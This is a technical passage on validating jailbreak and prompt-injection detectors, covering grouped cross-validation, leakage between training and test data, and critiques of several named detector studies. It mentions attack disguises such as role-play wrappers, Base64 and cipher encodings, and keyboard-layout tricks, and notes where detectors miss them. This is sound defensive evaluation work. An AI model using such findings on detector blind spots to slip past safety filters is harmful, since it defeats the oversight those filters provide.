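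Jin and colleagues grouped their questions, scenarios and queries by skill into eighteen classes of chemical and biological capability, such as toxicology and genetic engineering. They did this with a language model's help and sorted doubtful cases by hand. Two of the classes, chemical safety and general biology, contain 135 of the 200 open-ended queries, while seven others have scenarios but no queries. The query score therefore mostly measures performance on two families, and applying it to the seven families without queries is a prediction. The class boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Four scenarios fitted no class cleanly, including two outside the chemical and biological scope, so the researchers placed them under the nearest headings.

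Each family should contain whole clusters, whatever the basis for grouping. If AdvBench and StrongREJECT are two families, the 25 prompts they share belong to both, and the evaluator has to drop them or merge the two sets. Evaluators should also settle the families before looking at any scores, since they can usually find a grouping that makes a system look good. The choice should depend on how future prompts are likely to differ from the tested ones. A developer who expects attackers to invent new disguises needs families based on attack method. If the developer is instead about to offer an existing filter to customers in a new industry, holding out whole sources is more informative.

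## Splitting and validating by group instead of at random

Once the items are in groups, the evaluator has to choose which groups to keep whole when dividing the data into training and test sets. Twelve harmful prompts illustrate the options. Six are in plain language, with three wordings of a request about lock-picking (A1 to A3) and three of a request about car theft (B1 to B3). The other six are inside a role-play script, with three wordings of a request about forging cheques (C1 to C3) and three of a request about tapping phones (D1 to D3). Each of the four requests is a cluster, and the plain-language and role-play prompts are the two families. Each split below puts six prompts in training and six in the test set, and the evaluator would divide a set of benign prompts in the same way.

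| Split | Training set | Test set | What is new in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A1, A3, B2, C1, C2, D3 | A2, B1, B3, C3, D1, D2 | The wording |
| By cluster | A1–A3, C1–C3 | B1–B3, D1–D3 | The request |
| By family | A1–A3, B1–B3 | C1–C3, D1–D3 | The request and the role-play script |

The splits test the rewording, cluster and family claims, in that order. A random split is very unlikely to test either of the broader claims, because only six of the 924 ways to choose six test prompts out of twelve keep all four clusters whole. Two of those six also keep both families whole.

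### Procedures for holding out groups

Cross-validation, which tests on every item once, works with groups as well as with single items.

*Group k-fold* divides the groups among *k* folds, usually five or ten, and each fold serves as the test set once. A simple method assigns the groups from largest to smallest, each to the fold with the fewest items so far. Large groups make the folds uneven. Among the 66 laboratory questions that Jin and colleagues checked, the largest group of near-copies has 12 questions and would almost fill one of five folds.

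*Stratified group k-fold* is also meant to give every fold the same mix of labels. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to a widely used Python library, describes a greedy method that starts with the large groups containing mostly one label and puts each group in the fold where it leaves the labels most evenly spread. Suppose 18 items form four groups: six harmful items, six benign items, three harmful items and three benign items. Plain group k-fold with two folds could put all the harmful items in one fold and all the benign items in the other, so that each detector trains on a single label. The stratified method puts the six harmful items in fold 1 and the six benign items in fold 2, then adds the three benign items to fold 1 and the three harmful items to fold 2. Fold 1 ends up with six harmful and three benign items, and fold 2 with three harmful and six benign. Pairing the two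 large groups and the two small groups would have balanced the labels exactly, though with folds of unequal size. According to the guide, the greedy method can miss a perfect balance in this way, and train_test_split, the library's most convenient splitting function, cannot take groups into account.

*Leave-one-cluster-out* is useful when the data have no ready-made families. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) proposed it for predicting the properties of materials. They rescale the input features to a common range, shuffle the data and group the items with *k-means*. This algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They then leave out each cluster in turn, train on the others and predict the properties of the items left out. They do this for every *k*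 from 2 to 10 and report the median score and its standard deviation across the values of *k*.

For prompts, the features would be embeddings. These clusters are much broader than paraphrase clusters, since dividing 720 requests into ten clusters would put an average of 72 in each. K-means can also put two near-duplicates in different clusters. An evaluator can prevent this by running k-means on the average embedding of each paraphrase cluster, which keeps all the wordings of a request together.

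*Leave-one-dataset-out* treats each dataset as a group. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets before running it, because both consist of attempts to extract a password from a model with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Otherwise, when either one was held out, the detector would have trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts.

*Leave-one-category-out* groups datasets by attack type and leaves out one group at a time. Fomin used four categories: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, benign prompts and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. Papers use "LOCO" for both this procedure and leave-one-cluster-out, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

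| Procedure | Claim it tests | Groups it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group k-fold | Cluster claim if the groups are paraphrase clusters, family claim if they are families | At least *k* |
| Stratified group k-fold | The same | At least *k* with harmful items and *k* with benign items |
| Leave-one-cluster-out | Roughly the family claim, with families drawn by an algorithm | None in advance, but enough varied data for k-means to divide |
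| Leave-one-dataset-out | Family claim, for new sources | At least two sources with harmful items and two with benign items |
| Leave-one-category-out | Family claim, for new attack types | At least two attack types, preferably with several sources each |

These are the minimum numbers needed to run the procedures. A score from two or three families is weak evidence of the score on an unseen family, however many items each family contains.

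### Running the splits as a series

If a detector scores 97% under a random split and 70% when the evaluator holds out an attack type, the drop may have several causes. The held-out examples use an unfamiliar attack, come from unfamiliar sources and have no closely related examples in the training data. The evaluator can separate these causes by running a series of splits on one dataset, each removing one more kind of overlap, with the same model and amount of training data.

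The comparison is cleanest if the test items also stay the same and only the training set changes. The evaluator picks test prompts of one attack type from one source and trains the detector four times. The figures below for recall (the share of harmful test prompts that the detector catches) are invented.

| Split | Siblings of test items in training? | Same source in training? | Same attack type in training? | Recall |
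|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97% |
| By cluster | No | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| By source | No | No | Yes | 78% |
| By attack type | No | No | No | 70% |

The detector's score falls by 7 points without the near-duplicates, 12 without the source, and 8 without the attack type. Because the test prompts are identical in all four rows, harder prompts can't explain any of the drop. Collecting prompts from more sources would probably help this detector more than adding more attack types from the sources it already has.

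The 12 points cover everything specific to the source, including its topics and labelling rules as well as its style. The size of each drop could also change if the evaluator removed the attack type before the source, although the sum of the two drops would stay the same.

The series works only if the attack type occurs in more than one source. In the collection Fomin used, an evaluator could hold out HarmBench and still train on similar requests from AdvBench. But only one dataset is devoted to password extraction after the merger. Holding it out removes nearly all the examples of that attack, so the last two rows would be almost the same test.

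### Gaps that come from the training set

The four training sets should have the same size and the same balance of labels, because a difference in either can look like a failure to generalise.

Detectors usually improve with more training data, so a difference in training-set size can look like a failure to generalize to new families. The scikit-learn documentation notes that if performance is still rising steeply with training-set size, even five- or ten-fold cross-validation overestimates the error, since each model trains on only part of the data. Suppose a detector does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar families, but makes errors on 10% of prompts after training on 2,000 items and on 13% after training on 1,000. If the random split leaves 2,000 items for training and the family split leaves 1,000, the error rate will be 3 percentage points higher under the family split solely because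 the training set is smaller. The evaluator can avoid this by cutting every training set to the size of the smallest.

Training sets with the same number of items can still contain different numbers of requests. In a collection of 200 clusters, each with four wordings of one request, a random 80% of the items includes at least one wording of almost every request, while a grouped 80% contains all the wordings of 160 requests and none of the other 40. Part of the drop in score between the two splits may come from less variety in training, and no choice of training set can match both the number of items and the number of requests. The evaluator can train on 120, 140 and 160 clusters and check whether the grouped score is still rising. If it has levelled off, the missing requests probably matter little.

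Leaving out a category can greatly change the label balance. In Fomin's collection, 47% of the items are malicious. Going by the published dataset sizes, leaving out the benign category raises the malicious share of the training data to about 77%, and leaving out indirect injections lowers it to about 30%. The amount of training data also depends on which category is left out, because indirect injections make up a quarter of the collection and plain harmful requests less than 1%.

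A detector that outputs probabilities combines the evidence in a prompt with the share of harmful prompts in its training data. Suppose a prompt's features are twice as likely in harmful prompts as in benign ones. If 47% of the training data is harmful, the odds that the prompt is harmful are 2 × 0.47/0.53 = 1.77, which is a probability of 64%. If 30% is harmful, the odds are 2 × 0.30/0.70 = 0.86, or 46%. With a threshold of 50%, the first detector flags the prompt and the second does not, although both give the evidence the same weight. The lower share of harmful training prompts therefore reduces recall, but the AUC within the fold stays the same because the order of the prompts has not changed.

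Fomin offset this effect by giving the two labels equal total weight in training. Stratified folds also help. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) switched to them in *Gate AI* after plain group k-fold had mixed the effects of leakage and label balance.

### Choosing settings and thresholds

Developers usually try several versions of a detector. If they choose the version with the best score on the held-out groups and then report that score, it will be too high, because those groups have helped to select the version. Nested validation separates the two steps:

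1. Hold out one group, or one fold of groups, as the outer test set.
2. Divide the remaining groups into inner folds, keeping each group whole.
3. Train every candidate version on the inner training folds and score it on the inner test folds.
4. Pick the version with the best inner score, and use its scores on the inner test folds to set the decision threshold.
5. Retrain that version on everything outside the outer test set, and score the outer test set once.
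6. Repeat with the next outer group.

With 17 datasets, ten candidate versions and five inner folds, this takes 850 inner training runs and 17 final ones. A logistic regression on stored activations trains in minutes, but a developer who fine-tunes a language model for each run may have to compare fewer versions.

The inner folds need the same kind of grouping as the outer ones. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, a review of validation methods in ecology, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) warn that model selection favours overly complex models when the validation data depend on the training data. Suppose one version of a detector is right on 99% of rewordings and 60% of new requests, while a simpler version is right on 95% and 80%. Random inner folds consist mostly of rewordings, so they select the first version. The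 outer test then correctly gives that version 60%, but grouped inner folds would have selected the version that scores 80%.

The same applies to thresholds. In random inner folds, most benign prompts have siblings in the training data, so the detector gives them very low scores. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate on those prompts may have several times that rate on benign prompts from a new source. Fomin found the threshold with the best F1 score on each held-out dataset (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct). These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold tuned on one source can be far from the best one for another.

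Fomin's comparison of four language models used leave-one-dataset-out accuracy both to choose which layers and token positions the probe reads and to test the probe. Average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and position, and the main results for that model use the second-best. Choosing this way makes the held-out scores slightly too high, so the true gap between random and grouped validation is probably a little larger than reported.

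### Scoring the held-out groups

AUC compares harmful items with benign ones, so it is undefined for a held-out group that contains only one kind. Such groups are common in safety data. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin's merger, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. For these groups, the evaluator should fix one threshold in advance and report recall on the harmful groups and the false-alarm rate on the benign ones. Both figures are necessary because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

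If a dataset has no benign items, an AUC computed with benign items from another dataset depends on which items the evaluator borrows. With the Enron emails, for instance, differences in format alone could bring the AUC close to 1.

Pooling the scores from all folds to compute a single AUC creates another problem, because each fold has its own detector and the detectors' scores may be on different scales.

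| Fold | Score of the harmful item | Score of the benign item | AUC within the fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each detector ranks its own items perfectly. Pooling the scores gives four pairs of a harmful and a benign item, and one pair is in the wrong order because the harmful item from fold B (0.5) scores lower than the benign item from fold A (0.6). This lowers the pooled AUC to 0.75. Pooling can also raise the AUC, for example if the detectors for folds with mostly harmful items happen to give high scores to everything. scikit-learn warns against measuring generalisation with pooled predictions because they come from several distinct models.

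The best-known figure in Fomin's study, an AUC of 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out, comes from pooling the scores of 17 probes, each trained without a different dataset. Under ordinary cross-validation, the five probes train on random samples of the same data and are nearly identical, so pooling has little effect. Some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. These differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because the AUC within one held-out dataset, BIPIA, was only 0.655, and pooling cannot affect that figure. A variant of the probe had an average AUC of 0.867 on the six datasets with both labels and a pooled AUC of 0.838 on all 17, but the gap does not measure the effect of pooling alone because the two figures also differ in datasets and in a training setting.

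Computing the AUC within each fold and then averaging avoids the problem, if every fold contains both labels. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the inner folds to set a threshold for each fold's detector, then pool the verdicts instead of the scores. But if a single detector gives systematically higher scores to one source than to another, the lower pooled AUC reflects a real defect, because the detector will have to use one threshold for both sources after release.

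### The dispute over pessimism

Grouped validation nearly always gives lower scores than random validation. Researchers in other fields have argued for years about whether the lower scores are more accurate.

Materials science datasets often contain many variants of a few parent compounds. Meredig and colleagues point out that a single variant in the training set works as a "lookup table" for its relatives. They tested this on several datasets, including one of superconductors, where the task is to use a material's chemical formula to predict the temperature below which it conducts electricity without resistance. One of their models was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Another copied the value of the most similar material in the training set. The table shows the median correlation between predicted and actual values.

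| Property | Random forest, random folds | Random forest, clusters left out | Copying, random folds | Copying, clusters left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature (log) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectric performance (log) | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Under random folds, copying did almost as well as the random forest on two of the three tasks, so those scores are weak evidence of what the forest had learned beyond similarity. For superconductors, copying did better than the forest when whole clusters were missing from training. When the well-known compound yttrium barium copper oxide was missing from training but related copper compounds were included, the model correctly predicted a very high temperature. Without the related compounds, it predicted a below-average one, so someone searching for a new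 class of superconductors would have passed over the compound.

Meredig and colleagues also found that the results depend on how the algorithm draws the clusters. For steel, the standard deviation across values of *k*, the number of clusters, was 0.37, larger than the median correlation of 0.24. In artificial data with three natural clusters, performance fell sharply when *k* was also three. A single leave-one-cluster-out score can therefore be misleading.

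In ecology, the groups are often blocks of land, periods of time or related species. Roberts and colleagues argue for keeping such blocks whole, because neighbouring observations resemble each other and a model can exploit this without learning what drives the outcome. They also warn that if the blocks follow a gradient such as temperature, leaving one out may remove all the cold sites from training, so the model is tested on conditions missing from its training data. The measured error will then be too high if future sites are similar to the ones in the data. Falsely linking prompts can also make the measured error too high.

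Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few earlier studies had checked whether blocked estimates were closer to the true error, and not merely higher. Their own simulations and case studies favoured blocking when the goal was to predict new data. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) checks this more directly, using records of one plant and one fish species to compare scores from several kinds of cross-validation with scores on independent data from later periods. Random splits overstated the AUC by up to 0.16, and blocking removed much of this bias. Two species are a small sample, but this is better evidence than comparing one split with another because the test data came from outside the cross-validation.

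The main objection comes from researchers who make maps. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, treated an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 locations from it, trained a random forest on them and predicted the rest of the map, so they could compare each validation method's estimate with the actual error. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the locations were spread evenly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases.

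One of these methods excludes all training points within 350 km of the test point. In a study area of 928 by 1,642 km, this removes about a quarter of the region for a test point near the middle. Most places on the map have training points much closer than that, at least when the sample is well spread. The spatial methods therefore used the error at remote places as an estimate for the whole map. Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a fresh *probability sample* of the mapped area, in which every location has a known, positive chance of selection. Test points may then lie close to training points, as long as they do so no more often than other points on the map. For clustered data without such a sample, they expected leaving out whole clusters to correct the optimism of random folds but probably overestimate the error.

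Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation and added two cases, one with moderate clustering and one where the model must predict for a region with no training points. They measured the distance from each location on the map to its nearest training point, and compared it with the same distance for each test point during cross-validation. With random folds, the test points were too close to the training points in every case except the randomly spread sample. With spatial blocks, they were too far away in every case except the new region. They conclude that most real tasks lie between these extremes, and recommend choosing folds so that the two sets of distances match.

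### Matching the split to the target population

The results from mapping and materials science are consistent, because researchers in the two fields were predicting for different populations. Whether a grouped score is too pessimistic depends on how much the prompts the system will receive differ from its training data.

A developer with logs from an earlier version of a product can measure this by drawing a random sample of logged prompts and finding the closest training prompt for each, using the same embeddings, judge and cut-offs as for grouping the test items. Suppose 70% of the sample are rewordings of training requests, 20% are new requests from known families, and 10% belong to new families. If the detector's accuracy on these groups is 99%, 93% and 70%, its expected accuracy on the logged traffic is 0.7 × 99 + 0.2 × 93 + 0.1 × 70 = 94.9%. A family split alone would give 70%, which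 is far too low for this traffic. A random split might give close to 99%, implying about 1 error per 100 prompts instead of 5. Labelling the sampled prompts and scoring the detector on them directly would be better still, since this is the probability sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend. However, attacks may be so rare in the logs that a random sample contains very few.

The calculation also assumes that future traffic will resemble the logs. That is reasonable for ordinary users, and therefore for false alarms, but nobody can randomly sample attacks that do not exist yet. For a claim about new attacks, the relevant score is the one on held-out attack types, even if such attacks make up a tiny share of traffic. That score may still be too optimistic. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the drop after release when the datasets were built by similar methods, and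 that it does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the detector.

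## Finding leaks that survive a grouped split

Even under a grouped split, information about the test items can reach the detector through links that nobody recorded, features computed from the whole dataset, and decisions the evaluator makes after seeing scores. Such leakage is common wherever researchers use machine learning. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found 20 papers documenting errors that affected 329 studies across 17 fields. Leakage occurred in all 17 fields, and they regard the total of 329 as a lower bound.

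Their taxonomy has three broad headings: training and test data without a clean separation, features the model should not have, and test data from the wrong population. All three apply here. A missed paraphrase or a threshold tuned on test groups breaks the separation. The detector should not have a feature computed from test labels. A test of "unseen" attacks that uses the same templates as the training data samples the wrong population.

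### Test items with relatives in the training data

Clustering misses some paraphrases, and those can end up on both sides of the split. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, show how many links a text search can miss. They built a small guard model for Russian and English, then searched its training data for runs of words shared with the benchmarks they had used to test it. As a check, they planted test items in the training data, and the search found both full copies and copies with a fifth of the text cut off. It matched at least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections, but only 0.07% of an English set of translations of the same items.

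Oblakov and colleagues warn that the low English figure does not show independence from the training data, since their search works within one language. Planting copies tests a search only on the kinds of copy planted, so it makes sense to plant paraphrases and translations too. The evaluator can also use a similarity measure not used for the clustering to find the 100 or so test items closest to the training data, then read each one alongside its closest training item. If any pair turns out to be a rewording, the clusters need merging and the split needs redoing.

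Variants cause a larger leak when a developer generates them before splitting the data. With nine versions of each request and a random 20% of the items held out, only about one test item in 400,000 has no other version of the same request in training. Clustering by text may not fix this, since it misses many encoded and translated versions. If the dataset still records which request each variant came from, the evaluator can look for requests with versions in both training and test. The simplest fix is to split the original requests first and then generate the variants.

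In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B to recognise harmful prompts. They took 5,445 prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails, used 2,000 for training and held out the rest. After this split, they made paraphrases, translations and encoded versions of the held-out prompts only. The detector's AUC was 0.985 on the held-out originals and 0.858 on their paraphrases. If they had paraphrased first and split afterwards, many test paraphrases would have had their originals in the training set, and the paraphrase AUC would probably have been higher.

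This order prevents only one kind of leak. Luo and colleagues removed duplicates from the source prompts but don't describe checking them for rewordings, so the 0.985 may still be based partly on requests that appear in the detector's training data with different wording.

A template can also appear on both sides of the split, even when each request stays on one side. This undermines the family claim but not the cluster claim. Oblakov and colleagues found that about 10% of the items in S-Eval, a public set of attacks, overlapped with their training data. All of these items came from one category of jailbreaks, whose wrappers (the text around the request) appeared word for word in training. The model caught 99.6% of that category and 78.4% of the other 9,000 attacks. Including the category raised the overall figure to 80.6%. Some of the difference may be because these jailbreaks are easy to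 spot.

Holding out a template gives a cleaner measure. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a detector to predict which wrapped harmful requests the model would answer harmfully. Its AUC was 0.930 when they kept each request in one fold, and 0.875 when they tested it on wrapper families left out of training.

A template or generator does more damage if it appears with only one label, because the detector can then recognise it instead of the harm. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, using Base64 and two simple ciphers, their detector had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic that measures how evenly a text uses different characters reached 0.997 or more without a language model. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. Grouping cannot fix this leak, because the cue is present in every fold. Training a classifier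 on surface features alone, such as length and character frequencies, is a quick way to find it. Researchers can fix it by applying each template to both labels, as Oblakov and colleagues did with 78 of their 84 wrappers.

### When clustering the whole dataset is safe

Evaluators normally cluster all the items before splitting, including future test items, because clustering the training items alone would miss links between training and test items. This is harmless if the clusters are used only to assign items to folds, since the detector is never given the clusters. Using labels to balance the folds is harmless for the same reason.

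Clustering can cause a leak when the detector takes its results as input. The worst case is a feature that gives the share of harmful items in each item's cluster, computed over the whole dataset. If every cluster has a single label, this feature is 1 for harmful items and 0 for benign ones. A detector using only this feature scores 100% on held-out clusters, even though the split is perfectly grouped.

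Cluster numbers without labels are less dangerous. If the split keeps clusters whole, a test item has a number that never occurred in training, so the detector can't have learned anything about that number. Distances to cluster centres can leak a little. The test items helped determine the centres' positions, so the centres fit them better than they would fit new prompts. TF-IDF weights and rescaled activations have the same problem if the developer computes them from all the data.

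The fix is to compute such features from the training folds alone, then assign each test item to the nearest existing centre. If the score drops after this change, a leak probably inflated the earlier score. Cleaning the data needs similar care, because deleting every cluster with conflicting labels, for example, also removes ambiguous prompts from the test set, and the detector will still receive such prompts after release.

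### Decisions made after seeing the scores

Clustering at similarity cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gives an evaluator three different splits and perhaps scores of 81%, 86% and 91%. Each cut-off is defensible, but choosing 0.9 because it gives 91% makes the result too optimistic. Readers can't detect this from the published score, but they can ask for the score at every cut-off. Choosing the cut-off from hand-labelled pairs before training any detector is better still.

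Tuning thresholds on held-out groups also raises scores. Luo and colleagues measured this effect on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset that their detector had not trained on. The F1 score rose from 0.559 with the original threshold to 0.664 after they reset the threshold using labelled WildJailbreak prompts. For the paraphrases, it rose from 0.734 to 0.769. A developer who tunes thresholds on the held-out groups will report something like the higher figures, but the product will have to run with a threshold chosen in advance.

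Comparing the two scores shows how large the effect is. The developer can avoid it by tuning on one set of prompts and checking on another. Luo and colleagues split their held-out benign prompts in half, set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on one half, and measured 5.7% on the other. For a 10% target, they measured 11.1%.

Reusing the held-out groups to compare versions of a detector also inflates the best score, even if nobody tunes a threshold. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 1,000 independent items. The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best version would score about 91.8%. If the items are clustered and provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, it would score about 95.6%. Similar versions tend to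 make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation.

Oblakov and colleagues used three test sets to accept or reject changes during development, and did not record how often they did so. They reserved a fourth set and scored the final model on it once. The model wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies in the reserved set (56%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two of the development sets. Reuse of the development sets is unlikely to explain all of this increase, since the reserved replies are mostly role-play and look unusual. The reserved requests were all attacks, and the model missed 9.0% of them, fewer than the 11.4% and 20.6% it missed on the same two development sets.

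Their error analysis gives a clearer example of how repeated testing can shape a model. One disguise imitates Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this disguise, partly because the test script left five letters unchanged that the training script had turned into punctuation. Aligning the two scripts and rebalancing the training data lowered the figure to 12.5%. On a standard Russian keyboard, those letters share keys with punctuation and brackets, so aligning the scripts brought the training data closer to the test but perhaps further from what users would type.

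Developers can limit leakage from repeated use of the held-out groups by logging every use and reserving some groups for a single final run. If the score on the reserved groups is much lower than the earlier scores, and the groups are similarly difficult, the earlier scores were probably too high.

### NeuroArmor's 18% match rate

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence that looks up stored material from its training data, so overlap with the test data could directly affect its results. For each prompt, the system needs three "safe variants" that keep the topic but ask for something harmless, such as a risk analysis or a lawful alternative. It compares the model's internal state on the prompt with its states on the variants, and intervenes if they differ too much.

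Lin and colleagues prepared a bank of topic summaries and safe variants from the jailbreak training data. It covers the 1,725 topics that remained after they removed duplicates from 8,456 prompts. The system normalises the text of each incoming prompt and looks for a match in the bank. If it finds one, it reuses the stored variants. Otherwise it fills in fixed templates.

The overlap audit found no complete row shared between the data behind the bank and the held-out prompts, and no shared goals across the split after normalisation. It also gives an 18% "exact-match rate to stored phase-1 variants" for held-out prompts. The lookup procedure suggests this means that for 18% of held-out prompts, the system found an entry in the bank and reused variants prepared from the training data. The literal reading, that 18% of the held-out prompts are identical to a safe variant, is hard to believe if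 the prompts are jailbreaks, since the variants are requests for risk analyses and explanations of refusals.

Even so, the 18% is hard to reconcile with the two zeros. The lookup may ignore differences that the overlap check counts, such as the name of the source dataset, or the 18% may come from a different pool of prompts. Lin and colleagues do not say which pool they used or explain the discrepancy. A match can give the system an unfair advantage because some stored summaries draw on the dataset's own statement of the attacker's goal, which would not be available for a new attack.

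The published counts limit how much reused variants could matter. Of 2,416 held-out jailbreaks, 1,004 (41.6%) succeeded without the defence and 38 (1.57%) with it. If the 18% refers to this pool, about 435 prompts had a match and 1,981 did not. Of the unmatched prompts, at least 569 (28.7%) succeeded without the defence and at most 38 (1.9%) with it. Reused variants therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. Lin and colleagues could settle the question by reporting results for matched and unmatched prompts separately.

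Shared attack methods are a more serious limitation. The bank and the 2,416 test prompts come from the same pool of jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence about new methods. Lin and colleagues also tested the defence on SafeMTData, a set of multi-turn attacks they had kept out of the bank. Of these attacks, 13.8% succeeded despite the defence. They are also harder to stop, since 83.7% succeeded without it.

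### The Gate AI harness

The Gate AI harness of May 2026 runs many leakage checks, so it is a good test of how much such checks can show. Goehausen and Sousa use it to evaluate Gate, their own detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The data consist of 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, and about 73% of the samples are attacks.

The main results come from five random folds, balanced by label. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms at or below 1%, Gate has an F1 score of 97.4% and catches 95.4% of attacks. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 rises to 98.7% and the false-alarm rate to 4.2%.

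A second run uses grouped folds. Its composite key links two rows if they are pieces of the same long prompt, or if MinHash finds that they share about 80% or more of their five-character shingles. Union-find then merges the linked rows into groups. The difference in F1 between the random and grouped folds is meant to measure leakage. Goehausen and Sousa explain how to interpret this difference but do not report its value.

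A small difference would be weak evidence anyway. Every prompt in this dataset fits into one piece, so the first kind of link never applies and the key depends entirely on MinHash. With five-character shingles that include spaces, "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the way to pick a lock?" have a similarity of 0.26, far below 0.8. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the key can miss paraphrases, translations and encodings, and that the difference is uninformative if the dataset has no near-copies to group. They do not report how many near-copies they found.

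Two other choices probably make the results look better. In the grouped run, Goehausen and Sousa still split each training set at random to pick a threshold and decide when to stop training, so near-copies can fall on both sides of that inner split. They also seem to have fitted the main threshold to the same held-out predictions it is scored on. They describe it this way in two parts of the report, but in a third they write that it came from separate validation data. If they did use the held-out predictions, fitting one threshold to 12,111 samples should add little to F1, but the 1.0% false-alarm rate is a limit they imposed and is weak evidence of the rate on new benign prompts.

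The random folds also make it hard to compare Gate with other products. On the deepset benchmark, Gate's F1 is 88.7%, compared with 82.3% for the commercial detector Lakera Guard at the same false-alarm rate. Gate had trained on about four fifths of deepset before being tested on the rest, while the Lakera figure comes from an outside test of a finished product. Lakera may also have trained on deepset, but nobody outside the company can easily check. Using leave-one-dataset-out scores for Gate would make the comparison fairer.

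### What the diagnostics can detect

The classifier that only copies labels from siblings is a useful test case for the diagnostics because it cannot recognise harm. The table assumes that each cluster contains four paraphrases, that these share too few strings for MinHash to link them, and that no cluster spans two datasets.

| Diagnostic | Reassuring result | Result for the copying classifier |
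|---|---|---|
| Score existing predictions against shuffled labels | AUC near 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Train a classifier to tell training items from test items | AUC near 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Compare scores on training and test items | Small gap | About 0.4 points |
| Compare scores across folds | Similar scores | About 99.6% in each |
| Compare random and grouped folds | Small gap | About 0 |
| Leave out one dataset at a time | Small drop | Drop to 50% |

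Only the last diagnostic exposes it.

Shuffling the labels after the detector has made its predictions breaks any connection between them, so even a detector that had memorised every test label would get an AUC of about 0.5. Goehausen and Sousa report 0.5146 and conclude that row-identity leakage plays no part in the predictions, but the check would have given about the same result with leakage.

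Their F1 score on the shuffled labels, 84.44%, is also odd. The published recall and precision imply that Gate flags 70% to 73% of the samples, so their own formula gives a chance F1 of 71% to 73%. A detector that flagged every sample would score 84.44%, so the calculation probably did not use Gate's actual verdicts.

The classifier that tries to tell training items from test items measures how different the two sets look. Random folds guarantee an AUC near 0.5 whether or not paraphrases of the same item appear in both sets, so a value near 0.5 doesn't rule out leaks. If the test set contained an unseen family, such as role-play prompts after training on plain ones, the AUC should be well above 0.5. A value near 0.5 is therefore a warning sign for a claim that scores carry over to unseen families.

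Leakage narrows the gap between training and test scores, so a small gap is not enough to rule out overfitting. Similar scores across random folds show only that the folds resemble each other.

Leaving out a dataset is more informative, and Goehausen and Sousa run this test. They report that performance on one benchmark, ilion-bench, falls well below the average, and they attribute this to the benchmark's role-playing structure. Gate's F1 on ilion-bench is 74.6% even in the main results, where the detector trained on other items from the same benchmark.

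### Shuffling labels by cluster

A shuffle can detect leakage if the evaluator changes the labels before training and keeps siblings together:

1. Shuffle the labels among the clusters, so that all items in a cluster get the same new label.
2. Rerun the whole procedure with the new labels, including features, splitting, training and model selection.
3. Score the new detector against the shuffled labels.
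4. Repeat with other shuffles and average the scores.

The new labels are unrelated to harm, so the detector can predict a test item's label only if it learned that label from a sibling. If half the clusters are harmful and the split keeps every cluster whole, no detector can score above 50% on average. The copying classifier's results, with clusters of four and a random or grouped 20% as the test set, show why both changes are necessary.

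| Check | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels and score existing predictions | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffle labels item by item and retrain | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffle labels by cluster and retrain | 99.6% | 50% |

Retraining on labels shuffled item by item does not reveal this kind of leak, because siblings get unrelated labels and copying a sibling's label no longer helps. Goehausen and Sousa mention that their harness can also retrain on shuffled labels, but they define the shuffle by item, so it would miss the leak too.

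The check also catches the feature that gives each cluster's share of harmful items. If the evaluator recomputes that feature from the shuffled labels, the detector scores 100% under a grouped split, when it should score 50%.

The clusters used for the shuffle should come from a different source than those used for the split. Suppose the clustering fails to link two wordings of the lock-picking question, so that one ends up in training and the other in the test set. A shuffle based on the same clusters gives the two wordings independent labels, so the detector gains nothing from the leak and the check misses it. Such a shuffle can find programming errors in the split, but not missing links. The second set of clusters can come from provenance records, a language model's judgements or a looser cut-off.

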